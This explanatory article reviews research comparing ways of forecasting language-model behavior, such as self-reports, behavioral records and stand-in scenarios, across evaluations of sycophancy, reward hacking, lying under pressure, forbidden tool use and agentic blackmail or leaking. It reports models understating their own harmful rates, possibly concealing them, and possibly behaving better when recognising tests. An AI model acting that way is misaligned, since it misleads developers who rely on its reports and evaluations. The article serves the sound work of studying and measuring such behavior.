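Most of the studies so far tested one kind of forecast on their own tasks, so their scores don't show which kind works best. Blandfort and Pawar scored fifteen forecasting methods on the same nine evaluations. Some methods ask the model about itself, some use its recorded behavior or run it on similar scenarios, and some use no data from the model. None fits a utility function or another goal to the model's choices, so the study compares asking with watching but doesn't test forecasts from inferred goals.

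### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

Two of the evaluations use the airline assistant. One measures how often it makes a change the policy forbids, and the other how often it transfers the customer to a human. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool when a safe one would work equally well. The agentic misalignment evaluation uses Anthropic's stories in which an AI agent can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

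The other five evaluations involve no long task. They measure sycophancy, accuracy on MMLU exam questions, lying under pressure (MASK), demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole (DiscrimEval), and reward hacking. In the reward hacking test, a graded exam gives the most points for an answer the model believes is wrong.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects or airline tasks, and a forecast gives a rate for each one. Six of the twelve model entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar used some of the conditions to choose the best settings for each method. They then wrote down thirteen expected results before scoring the forecasts once on the remaining conditions. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. They did not use the agentic misalignment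 evaluation to choose settings, so it also tests whether the methods work without tuning.

### One forecast from question to score

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 questions in each of 57 subjects. If it gets 16 law questions right, then abandons 4 of those answers when the user insists on a different option, its sycophancy rate for law is 25%. The researchers kept 23 subjects for the test and used the other 34 for tuning and as the model's record.

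For a direct self-report, the prompt describes a situation in which the model has answered a law question correctly and the user disagrees. The model then estimates in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. For item-informed self-prediction, the model is shown the actual law questions one at a time, along with the user's objection, and estimates how likely it is to change its answer. The forecast for law is the average of these estimates. Each question also has a control version about capable AI agents in general instead of "you".

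An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, uses the rates at which the model under test gave in on other subjects to forecast its rate in law. For stand-in sampling, GPT-5.5 writes 25 short scripts from a description of the situation, each with up to five user turns. The model under test responds to each script twice, and another model judges whether it gave in. The cross-model mean is the average rate at which other models gave in on the law questions.

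Each method gives 23 forecasts for each model, and its score is the correlation between those forecasts and the 23 measured rates. Even when Llama-3.3-70B was given the exact questions, its forecasts scored 0.20, below the cross-model mean, which scored 0.37.

### How well each method did

The table shows results averaged over all evaluations and models with usable measurements. Errors are in percentage points, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too low. Some methods only rank the conditions or have no published error.

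| Method | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-report | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| Stated priority between two values | 0.09 | 28 | −16 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| Model picks the situation where it is likelier to act | 0.22 | | |
| Model reads its own record | 0.19 | | |
| Analyst reads the model's record (two formats) | 0.28, 0.30 | | |
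| Model sees the exact items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| Exact items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Exact items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
| Model compares two exact items | 0.22 | | |
| Stand-in scenarios | 0.14 | 20 | −11 |
| Stand-in scenarios based on exact items | 0.11 | 21 | −12 |
| Average of other models' self-reports | 0.10 | 23 | −19 |
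| Cross-model mean of measured behavior | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

The second row is the most direct test of forecasting from stated values. The question names two values that conflict in the situation and asks in how many of 100 cases the model would put the first above the second. The answers predicted behavior hardly better than a plain self-report. Earlier studies also found gaps between stated values and choices, but this one adds a baseline of forecasts made without asking the model.

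A forecaster can't use the cross-model mean or the item-informed methods for a task that nobody has run, because they require finished test items. The remaining options are asking from a description of the task, having an analyst read a record of nearby behavior, and sampling on stand-in tasks. Having an analyst read a real record gave the highest average correlation of the three.

Stand-ins look better if the forecaster wants an approximate rate rather than a ranking. Their average error was 20 percentage points, compared with 25 for self-reports and 23 when the model saw the exact items. But these differences are small, and a forecaster can get a fairly low error by giving the same sensible number for every condition.

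The averages also hide large differences between evaluations:

| Evaluation | Self-report | Exact items, about itself | Analyst with record (best format) | Stand-ins | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.89 |
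| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Forbidden tool (PropensityBench) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Airline, policy violations | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Airline, transfers to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Agentic misalignment | 0.19 | 0.18 | no record | 0.56 | 0.30 |

"Best format" here means the analyst format with the higher overall average. Most of the cross-model mean of 0.53 comes from the evaluations in the first five rows, especially those based on exam subjects. None of the fifteen methods got above 0.24 for airline policy violations, so a developer trying to predict them would have had no good forecast. But the airline test has only seven conditions, and chance correlations over seven conditions have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the results for any one model there mean little.

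### Whose behavior the answers describe

A model can show self-knowledge only where its behavior differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is particular to one model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the cross-model mean and the model's measured rates, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is 0.56. The measured share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for airline violations. A model that could accurately predict its own behavior could therefore have done much better than the cross-model mean on airline violations.

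When models saw the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself (difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.03). The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the model better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several answers reduces random error.

A fairer test compares a model's answers with its own behavior and with the behavior of other models. On average, the answers correlated 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and 0.25 with that of other models. In a smaller test, six models forecast one another's exam accuracy, with each model identified by name. The other five models all predicted Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy better than it did.

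The wording of the generic question doesn't seem to explain these results. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions so that "you" appeared only in the final question or not at all. With the exact items, all versions scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the conditions used for tuning. They also checked whether a model that rated itself above AI agents in general for some condition behaved that way more than other models did, and found no relation in any of the four versions of this check.

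One result is more favorable to asking. The models' forecasts from the exact items contained some information that the cross-model mean lacked, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this information came from demographic bias and sycophancy. A model could get it by reading the items carefully, so it need not be self-knowledge. Direct self-reports added no detectable information.

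Frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare the two groups, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### The favorable bias

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had already predicted that self-reports would be too low.

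When a developer has to ask, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, with the exact items if possible. This removes most of the average bias but doesn't make the individual forecasts more accurate. The generic question had a slightly higher mean absolute error than self-reports, with or without the items (see the table of methods). On reward hacking, the generic answers were 31 points too high on average, while the self-reports were only 2 points too low. Overestimates like this offset underestimates elsewhere, so the average bias is small.

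A model also seems more likely to state a policy ("I would not") when asked what it would do, and to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In the wording test, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about agents in general.

Explaining the test more fully could make the denials stronger. When the description of the reward hacking test stated that the behavior meant choosing a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%.

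A model might also have the information but avoid admitting to anything harmful. To check this, the researchers used a list experiment, a survey technique in which the respondent says only how many behaviors on a list apply to it. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives its rate without a direct admission. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (interval −0.09 to 0.10). A model could still deliberately misreport its counts, so this doesn't completely rule out concealment.

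### What a real record is worth

Given the same record, the analyst forecast a model's behavior better than the model itself did, by 0.10 on average. Because the analyst might have been a better forecaster than some of the models, the researchers had six models each read the records of all six and forecast the missing rates. Forecasts from a model's own record scored 0.24, and those from another model's record scored 0.25. So the useful information was in the record, and any capable reader could extract it.

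The record helped most with lying under pressure and reward hacking, where the tested conditions share a simple structure with the recorded ones. It helped much less with agents. On the three agent evaluations that have a record, the analyst with the better overall average averaged 0.13, while asking the model which of two situations is more likely to produce the behavior scored 0.20. The general advantage of a record may not extend to agents, though there are too few conditions to establish that asking is better for them.

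A developer who has logs from the returns desk is also in a worse position to predict than the analyst in this study. The analyst's record came from the same evaluation as the test, with the same tools and scoring, and only the subject or task changed, whereas moving from the shop to the airline changes more than that.

### Why stand-ins mostly failed

Stand-in sampling tests the model in situations designed to resemble the new one, which should give it an advantage over a record. But the generated scenarios often failed to reproduce whatever made one condition riskier than another. They also triggered the behavior less often than the real tests did, which explains the bias of −11 points.

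A script with at most five user turns is a poor substitute for 40 steps of work in a live database, but that can't be the whole explanation, because stand-ins scored 0.01 on exam accuracy and −0.15 on reward hacking, where the real tests are short. Giving the scenario writer the rules of the test and ten of the real items raised the correlation by 0.22 on the conditions used for tuning, but this gain disappeared on the test conditions. The expectation that this would help was one of the three that failed.

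Sampling also takes more compute than asking, because for each condition the model has to take part in 50 conversations and a second model has to judge them. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget would usually do better to collect real records of similar work than to generate scenarios from a description.

### The exception on agentic misalignment

On agentic misalignment, stand-ins reached 0.56, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.68. Models that saw the exact scenarios reached 0.18, and asking them about AI agents in general gave 0.27. Stand-ins even beat the cross-model mean of 0.30, which was probably lower than usual because different models misbehave in different situations. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 35 scenarios of this kind, and no two models had the same pattern of misbehavior.

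Stand-ins based on the exact scenarios did worse, at 0.27. Blandfort and Pawar explain that the writer copied surface details, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that leads to the harmful choice. In copies of the story in which someone could die, models nearly always behaved well, although their real rates of harmful behavior went as high as 85%. Writers who had only the description produced scenarios that went straight to the decision. *AM-Bench* gives this explanation some support, since misbehavior there was close to zero when the scenario contained neither a threat to the agent nor an opportunity to act.

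The result deserves some weight because the researchers had fixed all the settings before making any forecasts for this evaluation. It also concerns the kind of rare, serious action that developers most need to forecast. But it is the best of nine results for stand-ins, and the other eight averaged about 0.11. The explanation also came only after the result was known.

The interval of 0.46 to 0.68 reflects differences between the seven model entries with usable results, not between evaluations. None of those entries came from Anthropic or OpenAI, because their models never misbehaved in these tests. The 24 conditions also come from only three basic stories. Much of the correlation could arise even if the stand-ins only showed which story was most likely to make a model misbehave.

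Anthropic's widely discussed scenarios may also have been in the training data of GPT-5.5, which wrote the stand-ins. If so, a short description could have been enough for it to recreate them, which wouldn't work for a situation nobody has written about. A good next test would use several unpublished, high-stakes scenarios and compare the results from stand-ins with the real results.

### Training a model to predict itself

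Developers could also try to train self-knowledge into a model. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first model. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama predicted it, and more training data didn't close the gap.

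This was early evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider can't get from examples of its behavior. But the advantage applied only to simple properties of short answers. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama (76.5% to 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Trained models also did no better than a simple guess at predicting properties of their longer outputs, such as whether a movie review they wrote would be positive.

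Blandfort and Pawar instead trained four models to report rates over many questions. The target was a model's tendency to say yes, measured by how much more often it endorses a behavior when that means answering "yes" rather than "no". Training improved forecasts on this target. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation between forecast and measured tendency across new categories rose from −0.17 to about 0.7.

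But training the models to describe their own tendencies also changed those tendencies, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B and 5 for Gemma-4-31B. If a model learns its old rates and then changes, its answers will partly describe its old behavior. The developer has to measure the new behavior to find out how much has changed, which removes much of the benefit of asking.

Training can also make a model's self-reports look better by changing its behavior. After Llama was trained on its own rates, its self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22. But the cross-model mean also improved by 0.13, because the training had made Llama behave more like other models, so only about 0.09 of the gain was specific to its self-reports.

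The gains rarely carried over to other kinds of questions. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, Llama's accuracy on single prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its score on self-reports of behavioral rates only went from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model may already compute its likely answer to a single prompt while reading it, so training only has to teach it to report the result. A rate across many situations wouldn't be computed at any one point, so training could only teach the model to memorize it. They did not test this hypothesis by examining activations.

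Training on more varied questions has worked somewhat better. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models nine kinds of questions about their own behavior, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Even frontier models made simple mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, adding a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, but GPT-5.5 predicted no change.

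Zeng and colleagues compared each model with a simple rule that uses only its overall record, such as always predicting the most common outcome. Reinforcement learning improved performance beyond this baseline in all three model families they trained, with some transfer to new kinds of questions. Training on long agent conversations helped two of the models on the short tasks but made the third worse.

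They created most of their training labels from the model's behavior before training. Updating the labels as the model changed made no significant difference, so drift seems to have been less of a problem than for Llama-3.3-70B. The final scores also compare each model's answers with its behavior after training. The size of the drift depends on the model and the training, so developers have to check for it.

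### Whether models have special access to themselves

Zeng and colleagues also had trained models predict one another. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, though in one test Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting their own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues found that their two small models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. Training still made the models better at judging whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, a kind of test it had not targeted. Training can therefore make a model better at forecasting without giving it special access to itself.

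Other 2026 tests did find an advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models without special training to predict their own behavior, such as a particular word of their answer or the side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations. Some of that advantage might come from the models' access to their earlier reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, showed it too.

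These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar. Naphade and colleagues asked about one prompt that the model could read, and a model may process that prompt in much the same way whether it is answering or predicting its answer. A developer who already has the prompt can just run it. For an untested deployment, the developer needs to know how often a behavior will occur across many situations, and the model can't read them all.

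To test introspection, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added patterns representing a concept such as text in capital letters directly to Claude models' activations, then asked the models whether they noticed anything. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

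In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could pass such a test just by noticing that something is unusual. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without altering its activations. The four open models they tested still often reported an alteration. In another kind of test, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and simple classifiers that saw only the input performed as well as the models.

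A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence for special access as mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate self-reports alone often can't settle the question, and cites work in which a model's apparent advantage came largely from similarity between models. Even if a model could reliably detect changes to its activations, that would not show that it knows how often it breaks an airline's policy.

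### Limits of the comparison

All nine evaluations are public, so the models may have seen the tests or discussions of them during training. That should have made it easier for them to predict their own behavior, which strengthens the negative result about asking. But the models may also have recognized the tests and behaved better than they would in real use, and the study doesn't control for this.

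The safest models are hard to score by correlation. The researchers excluded nine of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the model never showed the behavior in any test condition. Six more were too noisy to use. GPT-5.5, for example, never used the forbidden tool in PropensityBench's test conditions. Its self-report of 0% was correct, but the correlations leave it out. The answer still wasn't informative, because models that did use the tool also reported 0%.

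The results for frontier models therefore come mainly from short tasks. Blandfort and Pawar also tested reasoning only at low effort. More reasoning might help a model predict a long interaction, especially since the item-informed forecasts for agents used only the opening situation.

The cross-model mean depends on which other models are in the pool. The researchers never used one reasoning setting of a model to predict the other, but they kept related models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, in the pool. A developer whose model has no close relatives might get a forecast that scores worse than 0.53. A different pool would also change the estimates of how much behavior is specific to one model.

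The study covers general behavior across situations, so models might still report narrower traits accurately. For example, models trained to have an odd tendency can sometimes describe it. A developer could check whether a particular model can do this by asking it about behavior that has already been measured, then asking other models the same questions about that model.
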